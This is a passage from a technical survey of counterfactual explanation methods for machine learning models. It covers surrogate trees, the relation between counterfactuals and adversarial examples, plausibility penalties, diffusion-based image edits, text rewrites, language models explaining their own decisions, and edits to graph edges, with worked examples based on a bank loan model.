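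LORE trains the tree on artificial cases close to the clerk's. A genetic algorithm creates them by altering copies of the clerk's case over ten rounds. In the experiments, it produced about 1,000 cases, with a target of half receiving the same decision as the clerk and half receiving the other. Because LORE generates its own training data, it doesn't need the model's original data, though it does need realistic ranges for the features. MOC and GeCo instead use genetic search to find the counterfactual itself.

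Any surrogate can disagree with the real model. Across three datasets and three types of model, LORE's trees gave the same decision as the model for 96% of the original cases. But when Guidotti and colleagues built counterfactuals from the rules, the model agreed with the tree on only 59% of them. When they tried other ways of choosing the training cases, agreement on the counterfactuals was 35% to 50%.

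One likely reason is that LORE's counterfactuals lie just past a split in the tree, where a small error is enough to make them invalid. In the bank's model, for example, the required income rises steadily with debt, but an ordinary tree can only split on one feature at a time. A surrogate might therefore approve anyone with an income above 42, a debt of at most 11 and 2 years in the job. This is correct for someone who owes 8, but with an income of 42.1 and a debt of 10, our applicant would score 2.81 and the bank would refuse again. An explainer should test every counterfactual from a surrogate on the real model and, if one fails, try values further from the split.

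Feature tweaking, introduced in *Interpretable Predictions of Tree-based Ensembles via Actionable Feature Tweaking* (2017), doesn't need a surrogate because it uses the trees of the ensemble it explains. The original application was online advertising, where it suggested how to turn low-quality adverts into ones that a random forest would rate as high-quality. *Learning Decision Trees and Forests with Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) describes the algorithm in three steps:

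1. In each tree, list the leaves that give the desired decision.
2. For each of these leaves, find the cheapest change that would move the case into it.
3. Of these changes, return the cheapest one that reverses the decision of the whole ensemble.

The last step ensures that the counterfactual is valid, but the algorithm can miss counterfactuals that need changes from several trees. Suppose a forest has three trees and approves a loan if two of them vote for it. The first tree requires an income above 40, the second a debt below 8 and the third at least 4 years in the job. Our applicant fails all three conditions, and each change that feature tweaking considers changes only one tree's vote, so the algorithm returns nothing, although an income of 41 and a debt of 7 would get the loan approved. This may be why feature tweaking found no counterfactuals on two of the datasets in Parmentier and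 Vidal's tests.

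## Keeping counterfactuals realistic

Explainers that generate new cases can stay closer to the applicant than those that copy values from real customers, but they may describe a person unlike anyone in the data. One reason is that a distance such as weighted L1 adds up the changes to each feature separately, without accounting for which values tend to occur together. Another is that a model's approvals can be almost arbitrary where it has little data, which is probably why all of OCEAN's closest counterfactuals on the credit card data looked like outliers.

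The problem is worst for images, as Freiesleben (2020) explains in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*. A small greyscale picture of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, and nearly all combinations of pixel values look like noise. The training images fill a tiny part of the space of possible images, and images of different digits lie far apart. The nearest image that the classifier labels differently is therefore probably unlike any it trained on. Tabular data has fewer features and simpler dependencies between them, so the problem is usually milder.

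### Counterfactuals and adversarial examples

An attacker who wants to fool a classifier runs much the same search. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, compared Wachter's method with two well-known attacks, DeepFool and one by Carlini and Wagner. For a linear score with weights w that falls m points short, all three lead to the same change if the settings are right and the distance is L2:

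δ = m · w / ‖w‖²

In the loan model, w is (0.1, −0.2, 0.3), its squares add up to 0.14, and the applicant is 1.4 points short. The change is therefore 1.4/0.14 = 10 times w, or income +1, debt −2 and years +3. This is the same counterfactual we found earlier using L2 distance on the raw numbers, so an attacker who ran DeepFool on the bank's model would get the same figures.

The proof covers neural networks only through linear approximations around each case, so Pawelczyk and colleagues also ran the methods on income and bail data. They checked whether a counterfactual method and an attack ranked the features in the same order by how much they changed. The average rank correlation, where 1 means identical rankings, was between 0.90 and 1.00 for methods of the same family. It was as low as 0.63 between the attack DeepFool and a counterfactual method that uses a generative model to stay close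 to real data. These tests let every feature change, which makes counterfactuals look more like attacks than they would with the usual constraints.

Researchers disagree about what separates counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples. Wachter and colleagues described an adversarial example as "a counterfactual by a different name", but one that tends to use an unsuitable distance and describe an impossible world. In *Semantics and explanation*, Browne and Swift (2020) consider the two formally equivalent. They argue that adversarial examples need not be impossible, since attackers have fooled classifiers with real objects, and that a poorly chosen distance still produces an explanation, just a less relevant one. In their view, the difference is whether the features mean anything to people, who can understand "income +14" from a bank but not a list of changes to 300 pixels.

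Verma and colleagues distinguish counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples by their purpose. An attacker wants changes that nobody notices, while an applicant wants a few achievable changes. Freiesleben objects that the purpose depends on the user. An applicant might want a counterfactual in order to cheat, and an attacker might want a realistic case because it attracts less attention.

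Freiesleben argues that an adversarial example must be misclassified, while a counterfactual need not be. A perfect digit classifier would have no adversarial examples, but it would still have counterfactuals, such as a 9 that looks a lot like the original 3. If a loan applicant won approval by claiming two more pets than they have, that would be an attack, because the claim doesn't make them more creditworthy. Freiesleben also describes a smaller difference. An attack still works if it changes more than necessary, but a counterfactual with a needless change, such as a different gender, wrongly suggests that gender affected the decision.

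This definition is the clearest, but a bank can't easily apply it because nobody knows whether a hypothetical applicant would have repaid. Explainers instead measure how closely the counterfactual resembles real cases.

### Unjustified counterfactuals

One such check is whether any real case supports the model's decision. In *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training case and the model's decision stays the same along that path. An unjustified counterfactual lies in an isolated region that the model assigns to a class even though the region contains no correctly classified training case.

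Their test for such pockets works as follows:

1. Draw a ball around the case, just large enough to reach the nearest correctly classified training case with the other decision.
2. Fill the ball with random points and keep those that get the other decision.
3. Link any two of these points that are within a small distance ε of each other. Every point with a chain of links to the training case is justified.
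4. For the remaining points, search in wider and wider shells until their chain reaches another correctly classified case or stops growing.

A second test measured how often three explainers still returned a justified counterfactual in cases where more than a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. The explainers were HCLS, Growing Spheres and a version of LORE that returns cases instead of rules. HCLS looks for the case with the highest model confidence within a budget.

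| Data and model | Cases with unjustified counterfactuals nearby | Justified results: HCLS | Growing Spheres | LORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing, support vector machine | 29% | 95% | 93% | 100% |
| Half-moons (artificial), random forest | 37% | 83% | 67% | 83% |
| Iris flowers, random forest | 41% | 63% | 63% | 70% |
| Boston housing, random forest | 63% | 86% | 84% | 100% |
| Recidivism, random forest | 81% | 94% | 94% | 98% |

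Pockets were common, but on the housing and recidivism data the explainers usually avoided them, even in the cases most at risk. The explainers did worst on the two simplest datasets. Laugel and colleagues suggest that HCLS and LORE did better than Growing Spheres because they accept counterfactuals farther from the original case.

A justified counterfactual can still be absurd. The bank's linear model has no isolated pockets of approved cases, because every point on a straight line between two approved cases is also approved. An applicant with an income of 30 and 60 years in the same job is therefore justified. Laugel and colleagues also mention early experiments in which adversarial examples seemed to pass the test for justification, so the test may not distinguish adversarial examples from counterfactuals either.

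### Penalties for unusual cases

Explainers for tabular data keep counterfactuals realistic in four main ways. The first two add a penalty to the loss, and *Probabilistically Plausible Counterfactual Explanations with Normalizing Flows* (Wielopolski, Furman and colleagues, 2024) describes both.

The Contrastive Explanation Method (CEM) uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a case into a few numbers and then rebuilds it. An autoencoder trained on real cases rebuilds similar cases accurately and unusual ones badly, so CEM penalises candidates with a high reconstruction error, the difference between the original and the rebuilt case. *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) also uses reconstruction error to measure plausibility. But if the autoencoder was trained on all customers, the error can also be low for a candidate that looks like a typical refused customer.

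Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes (CEGP) addresses this by adding a penalty that pulls the candidate towards a prototype. To get the prototype, it compresses the approved customers in the same way and averages the ones closest to the applicant. Both methods only discourage unusual cases, so they can still return one if its shorter distance to the applicant outweighs the penalties.

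### Searching in a latent space

The third way is to search only among cases that a generative model can produce. A variational autoencoder has an encoder that turns a case x into a short list of numbers z, its position in a "latent space", and a decoder G that turns any z back into a case. Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems*, introduced REVISE, which looks for the z that minimises

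ℓ(f(G(z)), 1) + λ · c(x, G(z))

The first term penalises failing to get the desired decision, 1, and the second penalises distance from the original case. REVISE works as follows:

1. Train the autoencoder on the data used to train the classifier.
2. Encode the applicant's case to get a starting point z₀.
3. Decode the current z into a full case and compute the loss.
4. Move z a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeat step 3 until the model approves the decoded case.
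5. Report the features on which this case differs from the applicant.

Wachter's method would adjust income and debt directly, whereas REVISE adjusts z, and the decoder then changes all the features together in ways that resemble the training data. The result can only be as realistic as the decoder's output. For one credit card customer, REVISE recommended a latest bill of 2,060 and a highest bill over the past six months of 1,549, which is impossible because the six months include the latest bill. Joshi and colleagues point out this contradiction themselves and suggest that searching over the original features, with explicit constraints, could avoid it.

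*Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data* (Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci, 2019) introduced C-CHVAE, which samples random points around z₀ instead of following gradients, so it works with any classifier. C-CHVAE also holds features such as age fixed and gives them to the autoencoder as context, so that a 22-year-old gets suggestions typical of people that age. It measures distance in the latent space, so nobody has to decide how far apart two occupations are. But a short step in the latent space can still be a large change for the applicant.

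### Setting a minimum density

The fourth way states the requirement directly. Artelt and Hammer minimise the distance subject to two conditions, that the model gives the desired decision y′ and that

p(x′ | y′) ≥ δ

where p is the estimated density of real cases with that decision. Suppose the incomes of the bank's approved customers average 50 with a standard deviation of 5, and their debts average 6 with a standard deviation of 2, following two independent bell curves. The condition then becomes

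((income − 50) / 5)² + ((debt − 6) / 2)² ≤ r

If the bank chooses δ so that half of its approved customers pass, r is 1.39. "Income 44" leaves the debt at 10 and gives 1.44 + 4 = 5.44, which is above 1.39, so it fails. With the years in the job unchanged, the closest case that passes has an income of about 45.8 and a debt of about 7.7.

Real customer data rarely follows a single bell curve, so Artelt and Hammer fit several, solve the problem once for each and keep the closest result. Someone has to choose the number of curves in advance, and the method works poorly with many features. When Wielopolski and colleagues ran it on FICO's credit data, which has 23 features, it found no counterfactuals.

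Their own method, PPCEF, replaces the bell curves with a normalizing flow. This is a neural network that reshapes a bell curve into the distribution of the data through a series of reversible steps. To find the density of a case, the program traces it back to its point z on the bell curve and corrects for how much each step stretched the space around it:

log p(x′ | y′) = log p(z) − Σ log(stretch at each step)

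For example, in the one-step flow "income = 50 + 10z", an income of 44 corresponds to z = −0.6. The bell curve has a height of 0.333 there, and stretching the curve by a factor of 10 lowers the density to 0.033.

PPCEF minimises

d(x, x′) + λ · [max(0.5 + ε − P(y′ | x′), 0) + max(δ − p(x′ | y′), 0)]

where P is the classifier's probability for the desired decision and ε is a small margin. The procedure is:

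1. Train the flow on the labelled data to get a density for each class.
2. Set δ to the median density of the training cases.
3. Start from the applicant's case and change x′ by gradient descent, leaving the flow and the classifier fixed.
4. Continue until both penalties are zero and x′ can't get any closer to x without bringing one of them back.

The penalties need a high λ. With λ = 1, fewer than half of the counterfactuals on two of the datasets were valid. The first penalty, like DiCE's validity penalty, drops to zero soon after the model's prediction changes to the desired outcome. On the law school data, replacing this penalty with cross-entropy, a standard loss without this cut-off, raised the average distance from 0.37 to 0.97.

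The median is a strict limit, since about half of the real training cases fail to meet it. Wielopolski and colleagues tested PPCEF only on numerical features. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) extends the idea by requiring high density at every level of agreement among a set of models, and *CounterFlow* (2026) extends it to images with a related generative model.

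### Measuring plausibility

DACE, another method that Wielopolski and colleagues describe, limits the local outlier factor instead. This factor compares how crowded the data is around a case with how crowded it is around the case's neighbours. A value near 1 is normal, and a much higher value indicates an outlier. The other common measures are log-density and the distance to the nearest real case with the desired decision.

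These measures can give conflicting results. Suppose a bank has approved 19 customers. Eleven earn 40.0, 40.1 and so on up to 41.0, and eight earn 50, 55 and so on up to 85. The table compares two counterfactual incomes. The outlier factor uses two neighbours, and the density uses a bell curve of width 1 around each customer.

| Measure | Income 42 | Income 67.5 | More plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
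| Distance to nearest approved customer | 1.0 | 2.5 | 42 |
| Local outlier factor | 7.0 | 1.0 | 67.5 |
| Log-density | −2.5 | −6.3 | 42 |

An income of 42 is close to many customers' incomes, but its distance to the nearest one is ten times the gap between them, so the outlier factor marks it as abnormal. An income of 67.5 has few customers' incomes near it, but those are just as far from each other, so the factor does not mark it as abnormal.

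Measures of realism also disagree in experiments. Wielopolski and colleagues compared six methods on an artificial dataset of three clusters, including Keane and Smyth's, which copies differences between real cases. Keane and Smyth's counterfactuals ranked second by outlier factor, with a nearly perfect 1.02, but last by log-density, at −35.5. Artelt and Hammer's ranked second by log-density, although their outlier factor of 2.11 suggests outliers. This may be because log-density counts only cases of the desired class, while a case can have a normal outlier factor because it sits among cases of another class.

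*Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues, 2023) uses the average distance to many cases of the desired class, because the nearest real case may itself be an outlier. But when the class has several clusters, an unrealistic case can have a lower average distance than a real one. In the example above, an income of 45, which nobody has, is on average 12.1 from the approved customers, while the real customer who earns 70 is 21.3 from them. A designer should therefore report at least two measures, including one that the explainer didn't optimise.

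### What realism costs

In the bell-curve example, the density limit raised the scaled distance from 1.40 to 2.17 and the number of changes from one to two. Reversing changes that aren't needed for approval afterwards, as DiCE does, would undo the limit's effect. With an income of 45.8, the applicant could go back to a debt of 10 and still score 3.18, enough for approval, but the case would fail the density limit again.

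Searching in a latent space also tends to change many features. For the credit card customer with the contradictory bills, REVISE changed seven. Ustun and colleagues' method changed only two, but one of those changes was out of reach, because it required the latest payment to rise from 80 to 6,010.

Pawelczyk and colleagues measure this difficulty by how many percentiles a person has to move within the population. In their example, raising a monthly income from 2,500 to 10,000 moves someone from the 40th to the 95th percentile, a shift of 55 points, while cutting credit card debt from 5,000 to 3,500 is a shift of 20 points. Their experiments suggest that more realistic counterfactuals are harder to reach by this measure. The benchmark by Furman and colleagues shows a similar trade-off, with PPCEF and C-CHVAE among the most plausible methods and DiCE changing the fewest features. However,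 the benchmark favours PPCEF because it scores plausibility with the same type of flow that PPCEF optimises.

### Whether realism hides the model's behaviour

An auditor may want to see unrealistic counterfactuals. If a bank's model would approve someone for having spent 60 years in one job, an explainer that returns only realistic cases would not reveal that fault. Altmeyer and colleagues illustrate the problem with a digit classifier and an image of a 9. Wachter's method produced an image that still looked like a 9, while REVISE produced a convincing 7. The classifier classified both as 7s with high confidence. REVISE's image looks convincing partly because of its autoencoder, so it can make the classifier seem more sensible than it is.

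They propose that counterfactuals should be *faithful*, meaning consistent with what the model has learned about the desired class. (Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci use the same word for counterfactuals that fit the data.) To find out what the model has learned, they start from random inputs and repeatedly adjust them, with some added noise, to raise the model's score for the class. They measure a counterfactual's unfaithfulness as its average distance from the resulting samples.

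Their explainer, ECCCo, minimises

classification loss + λ₁ · distance + λ₂ · energy + λ₃ · uncertainty

where energy is the negative of the model's raw score for the desired class. The uncertainty term penalises cases for which several classes remain credible. No separate model of the data is involved, so the counterfactuals are realistic only if the classifier has learned realistic patterns.

The table shows results on California housing data for two sets of neural networks, one ordinary and one that also learned to generate realistic cases. Lower values are better.

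| Model | Explainer | Unfaithfulness | Implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Wachter | 4.04 | 1.13 |
| Ordinary | REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 |
| Ordinary | ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 |
| Also generates cases | Wachter | 1.71 | 0.99 |
| Also generates cases | REVISE | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| Also generates cases | ECCCo | 1.40 | 0.69 |

For the ordinary networks, ECCCo's counterfactuals were the most faithful and the least plausible. For the other networks, ECCCo and REVISE did about equally well on both measures. This supports the claim that faithfulness and plausibility conflict mainly when the model has learned unrealistic patterns. But ECCCo's advantage in faithfulness on the ordinary networks is small, and the measure favours ECCCo because it lowers the same energy function used to generate the samples. An ordinary classifier also learns only to tell classes apart, so it is debatable how much its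 scores reveal about what it has learned of a class's typical members.

Whether to require realistic counterfactuals depends on who is asking, since an applicant has no use for an absurd one, even if it is faithful to the model. A bank can also run the search with and without the realism constraint. If the unconstrained counterfactual is much closer to the applicant, the model approves unrealistic cases near that applicant, and a developer should look into why.

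The developer can then try to fix the model. In *Counterfactual Training*, Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026) generate counterfactuals while the model is still learning and penalise it when it scores them higher than real cases of the desired class. They also take counterfactuals from early in the generation process, when they have changed only slightly, and use them as adversarial examples that the model must learn to classify correctly. On three of the four real tabular datasets, this training reduced the average distance between counterfactuals and real cases by 10% to 11%. On the fourth, census data with many categorical features, it made no significant difference. The figure of up to 90% that the paper highlights comes from a different measure on an artificial dataset of concentric circles. Greater realism also required larger changes on one of the credit datasets, where valid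 counterfactuals that left age unchanged were 18% farther from the original cases.

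## Counterfactuals for images, text and graphs

"Income +14" is a useful explanation because income means something on its own, whereas a single pixel doesn't. Turning a frown into a smile changes hundreds of pixels in a photo, while an adversarial change too faint to see can reverse the same decision at a smaller distance from the original. A designer therefore has to decide what counts as one change before looking for the fewest or smallest changes. One change might alter a region or an attribute such as a smile in an image, a word or phrase in a text, or an edge in a graph.

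### Swapping regions between images

*Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019) replaces regions of one photo with regions from another. Suppose a classifier assigns one bird photo to species A and another to species B. The method looks for the smallest number of regions to copy from the second photo into the first so that the classifier assigns the edited photo to species B.

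An exhaustive version tries every possible swap, keeps the one that raises the score for B the most, and repeats until the decision changes. With a 7 by 7 grid on each photo, the first round has 49 × 49 = 2,401 possible swaps. A faster version gives the swaps continuous weights and adjusts them by gradient descent.

This is much like NICE, which copies an approved customer's values one at a time. But NICE always copies an income into the income column, whereas an image explainer could copy a wing over a beak. Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Making Heads or Tails*, therefore allow swaps only between regions that show the same part, and draw on several photos of species B. On three datasets of closely related categories, their explanations were 27% more consistent in matching like parts than a competing method's, and the search was about ten times faster. The result still combines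 pieces of different photos. *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals* (2021) warns that features taken from a real second image can leave more artefacts than features from a generated one, and the classifier may be responding to those artefacts.

### Generating images with a diffusion model

A diffusion model is a neural network that learns to remove noise from images. It can generate a new image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. DiME, which Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022) introduced in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, starts instead from the photo whose classification needs explaining. To turn "not smiling" into "smiling", it works as follows:

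1. Add noise to the photo x, giving z = √α · x + √(1 − α) · ε. Here ε is random noise, and α falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise level rises. DiME goes up to level 60 of 200, which leaves the coarse layout of the face intact.
2. Produce a clean version of z by running the diffusion model down to level 0. In the first round, the original photo serves as the clean version.
3. Run the classifier on the clean version and compute λ₁ · (classification loss) + λ₂ · (perceptual loss). The first term falls as "smiling" becomes more probable, and the second rises as the image looks less like the original. A small extra term penalises differences between pixels.
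4. Use the diffusion model to move z down one noise level, shifting the result in the direction that lowers the loss.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no noise is left. If the decision hasn't changed, start again with a higher λ₁. DiME tries 8, 10 and 15 before giving up.

Step 2 is necessary because the classifier learned from clean photos, so its gradients on noisy ones are unreliable. In a test on a small set of photos, DiME changed 97.9% of decisions, while a version that applied the classifier directly to z changed 19.7%. Adding and removing noise without guidance changed 8.6%, so a few of DiME's successes may be due to the noise alone. Step 2 also makes DiME slow, because cleaning the image again at every level takes about 1,800 runs of the diffusion model per explanation.

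The main experiment used CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photos with 40 yes/no labels such as "smiling" and "young". DiME changed 97.6% of the smile decisions and 98.9% of the age decisions. Jeanneret and colleagues compared it with DiVE, an earlier method that searches a latent space. For smiles, after they gave DiVE more optimisation steps to raise its success rate to 92.0%, the results were:

| Measure | DiME | DiVE |
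|---|---|---|
| FID, the difference between the generated images and real photos in a network's features (lower is better) | 3.17 | 36.8 |
| Faces that a recognition network still matches to the same person | 98.3% | 73.4% |
| Average number of attributes changed | 3.72 | 4.63 |

Jeanneret and colleagues question the last measure, although DiME does better on it. If smiling goes together with other attributes in the training photos, the classifier may have learned to use those too, and an explanation that changes only the mouth would hide this. They propose the correlation difference instead:

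CD = Σ |cₐ − c′ₐ|, summed over all attributes a

where cₐ is the correlation between smiling and attribute a in the labels, and c′ₐ is the correlation between the changes in smiling and in a across the counterfactuals. DiME scored 2.30 and DiVE 2.36, so they were almost equal. This measure has its own weakness, because it rewards agreement with the data. A classifier that ignores a correlated attribute should produce counterfactuals that leave it alone, and CD would penalise them.

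#### Faster and more local edits

FastDiME, from *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023), estimates the clean image in a single step. *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) does the same and also restricts where the image can change. At each noise level, it finds the pixels to which the classification loss is most sensitive (the top 5% when editing smiles) and edits only those and their immediate surroundings. It ran more than 30 times as fast as DiME.

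*Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and Sadlej, 2024) presents RCSB, which confines the edit to a region fixed in advance. The user can draw this region, so a doctor could check whether a change inside a suspicious patch would be enough to alter a diagnosis. ACE combines an adversarial attack with a diffusion model and then restricts the edit to the regions that changed.

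Guo and colleagues compiled the results in the table, partly from earlier papers. All columns except the last are for smiles in CelebA. The last column is for turning sorrel horses into zebras, or the reverse, in ImageNet, which has a thousand categories.

| Method | Decisions changed | FID | Split FID | Attributes changed | CD | Decisions changed, horse/zebra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 97.2% | 3.17 | 4.89 | 3.72 | 2.30 | 0% |
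| ACE (L1 version) | 97.6% | 1.27 | 3.97 | 2.94 | 1.73 | 47% |
| FastDiME | 99.0% | 4.18 | 6.13 | 3.12 | 1.91 | 14% |
| RCSB | 99.8% | 2.98 | 4.79 | 2.24 | 2.78 | 94.7% |
| MaskDiME | 100% | 0.71 | 3.29 | 2.78 | 2.41 | 99.7% |

FID favours methods that leave most of the photo unchanged, because unchanged pixels from real photos look real. Split FID reduces this bias by comparing the counterfactuals with a separate set of photos. DiME's FID is more than four times MaskDiME's (lower is better), but its split FID is only about 50% higher. The two methods with the tightest limits on where they can edit, RCSB and MaskDiME, also have the worst CD scores, which suggests that they may leave out changes that go along with smiling.

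The last column shows the risk of choosing an image explainer by its results on faces. DiME worked on nearly every smile but failed on every horse and zebra. MaskDiME did well on both, but Guo and colleagues caution that noisy gradients can misplace its mask on datasets with many categories.

### Replacing words

Martens and Provost's explanations delete words, which suits a classifier that only uses which words are present. But deleting "dull" from "The film was dull" leaves a fragment, and a classifier that takes word order into account may change its prediction because the sentence is incomplete rather than because the opinion is gone. Later explainers replace words instead.

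MiCE, a method from 2021, pairs the classifier with a language model that fills gaps:

1. Train the language model to fill gaps in texts, given each text's label.
2. Rank the words of the text by the size of the classifier's gradients.
3. Blank out the highest-ranked words and let the language model fill the gaps, given the desired label.
4. Run the classifier on the result. Blank out more words if the decision stays the same and fewer if it changes, to find the smallest edit that works.

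Polyjuice, also from 2021, is a language model that rewrites a sentence in a requested way, such as negating it or changing a quantity. It works without the classifier, so the user has to run the classifier on each rewrite and keep those that change the decision. A general-purpose large language model can also be given the text and prompted for a small edit that would switch the classifier's label. These rewrites usually read well, but the classifier still has to be run on each one to confirm that the label changes.

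Researchers also use such rewrites as training data, which needs correct labels, whereas an explanation has to change the classifier's decision. Suppose a classifier wrongly treats "not bad at all" as negative. Replacing the phrase with "very good" changes the decision and exposes the fault, so it is a valid counterfactual. But both versions are favourable, so labelling the original negative and the rewrite positive would train the next classifier to make the same mistake. A rewrite that turns praise into criticism is good training data even if the classifier's decision stays the same, but in that case it doesn't explain any decision.

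Studies sometimes blur this distinction. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) criticises two earlier studies that had language models rewrite text for putting the human label in the prompt without checking the model's own decision.

### Language models explaining their own answers

If a language model makes the decision, a user can ask it what would have changed its answer. Researchers test the reply by giving the altered case to the same model in a new conversation.

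Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, did this with seven models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. The models used two to four features to judge whether a person earned over $50,000, whether a house cost over $1.5 million or whether a patient had heart disease. Each task had fewer than 2,000 possible cases, so Mayne and colleagues could collect a model's answer to every one and look up the closest counterfactual. They then asked each model to alter a case so that its answer would change, either with no limit on the alteration or by altering the case as little as possible.

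The table gives averages over the seven models. Excess distance is how much farther the altered case is from the original than the closest counterfactual is, on a Gower scale where 1 is the greatest possible distance. It is measured only for valid counterfactuals.

| Task | Valid, no limit | Excess distance | Valid, smallest change | Excess distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97% | 0.13 | 36% | 0.02 |
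| House price | 96% | 0.36 | 20% | 0.03 |
| Heart disease | 98% | 0.36 | 27% | 0.02 |

With no limit on the size of the change, the models nearly always managed to change their answer, but they changed far more than necessary. When o3 had to edit a house's features to make it worth over $1.5 million, it chose the maximum size and number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors 46% of the time. When asked for the smallest change, the models usually changed too little to alter their answer. The low excess distances in the last column overstate how well they did, because the few small edits that worked were mostly for cases already close to the decision boundary. No model found the exact closest counterfactual in more than 32% of cases on any task.

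A likely reason for these failures is that the models didn't try to predict their own answers. In 30 reasoning transcripts from a version of DeepSeek-R1, the model often wrote about the boundary of some external classifier. Instructing it to predict its own answers raised validity only from 21% to 23%. Poor arithmetic doesn't explain the failures, since o3 picked the nearest of four cases correctly every time in a separate test. Unstable answers don't explain them either. When Mayne and colleagues reworded the income question in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4% of its failed counterfactuals failed under every wording.

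Dehghanighobadi and colleagues tested seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on longer and more varied texts. The table gives the range across models when the prompt set no limit on the edit. Edit size is the share of characters changed in valid counterfactuals, and its range excludes models that produced none.

| Task | Valid | Edit size |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions about people, such as loans | 33–90% | 14–61% |
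| Income from census data | 0–100% | 5–69% |
| Sentiment of financial tweets | 65–88% | 34–57% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 42–99% | 42–80% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 23–91% | 29–45% |
| School mathematics | 0–13% | 5–79% |

The 0% for income comes from a small Gemma model that almost never produced a usable text. In one mathematics problem, someone fills a box with 2 pounds of jelly beans, adds brownies until the weight triples, adds 2 more pounds of jelly beans, and then doubles the total with gummy worms. Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 16. When asked to alter the problem so that the answer would be 25, it changed the first 2 pounds to 3. The correct answer to the new problem is 22, but the model answered 26. Changing the first 2 pounds to 3.5 would have given 25.

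When the earlier conversation was left in view, a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model's validity on the mathematics problems rose from 0% to 86%, probably because the model could copy the requested answer from that conversation. A fair test therefore needs a new conversation.

The paper states that smaller models tend to produce valid counterfactuals more often, but its own results contradict this. With no limit on the edit, the larger of two models from the same family did better in 12 of 18 comparisons. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models and found that larger ones did clearly better. On film reviews, the smallest Llama's counterfactuals changed its own answer 3% of the time, compared with 82% for the largest. Across both of their tasks, each doubling in model size raised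 this rate by about 12 percentage points.

Kalyvas and colleagues also prompted the model to name the words behind its answer and then edit only those. The edits were usually smaller and overlapped more with the evidence people had marked, but they didn't consistently change the answer more often. A prompt can therefore make an explanation look more sensible without making it more accurate. A small edit to a review also doesn't show that the model can locate its decision boundary, because nobody can check every possible review to rule out a smaller edit.

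#### Newer models

These three studies used models much less capable than the best ones of late 2026. Two studies of newer models test related abilities, but neither has a model write its own counterfactual.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, explain their answers in ordinary language. Other models then predicted the answers to similar real cases, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

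(accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, the score is 6/20, or 30%. Scores ranged from 11% to 37%, so the explanations were informative but far from complete. Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle of not intervening, but when the men and women changed places, it made the car swerve into the men.

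*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI agent to search for counterfactuals from outside the model. The agent picks out an odd response, edits the prompt in several ways and measures how often the behaviour recurs. Google's Gemma 3, for example, misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. After the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred in 1 of 30. A full investigation cost about $1 to $2.

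Karvonen and colleagues then trained two models on such experiments to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. Both improved substantially, to about the level of Claude Opus 4.8, which saw only the transcript. But a model trained on another model's behaviour predicted it just as well as that model did itself, so the training hadn't given either one special insight into its own workings. This comparison covered only two 8-billion-parameter models, so larger ones may differ. Mayne and colleagues' 2026 study suggests that models can have such insight, because a model's own explanations were more useful than those of other models that had given the same answer.

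For now, a bank that uses a language model shouldn't rely on the model's own explanation of what would change a decision. The bank can instead use an ordinary search to generate altered applications and query the model about each. In the 2025 study by Mayne and colleagues, checking every possible house took only 1,600 queries and found the exact closest counterfactual.

### Changing the edges of a graph

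In a graph, nodes might be bank accounts and edges the transfers between them. Suppose a fraud model flags a customer if more than half of the accounts they deal with are suspicious. A customer who deals with five accounts, three of them suspicious, is flagged because the share is 60%. Removing one of the suspicious links would lower the share to two out of four, or 50%, and the model would clear the customer.

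CF-GNNExplainer finds such deletions for graph neural networks, which combine information from neighbouring nodes. It gives each nearby edge a number between 0 and 1, adjusts these numbers by gradient descent, and deletes the edges that end up below 0.5. The loss penalises both an unchanged decision and the number of deleted edges.

CF-GNNExplainer can't add edges. One more link to an unsuspicious account would also clear this customer, because only three of the six linked accounts would then be suspicious, but the method can't find that change. Martens and Provost's method has the same limitation, since it only deletes words. Allowing additions makes the search much larger, since a graph with 30 nodes has 435 possible edges, and most of them are usually absent.

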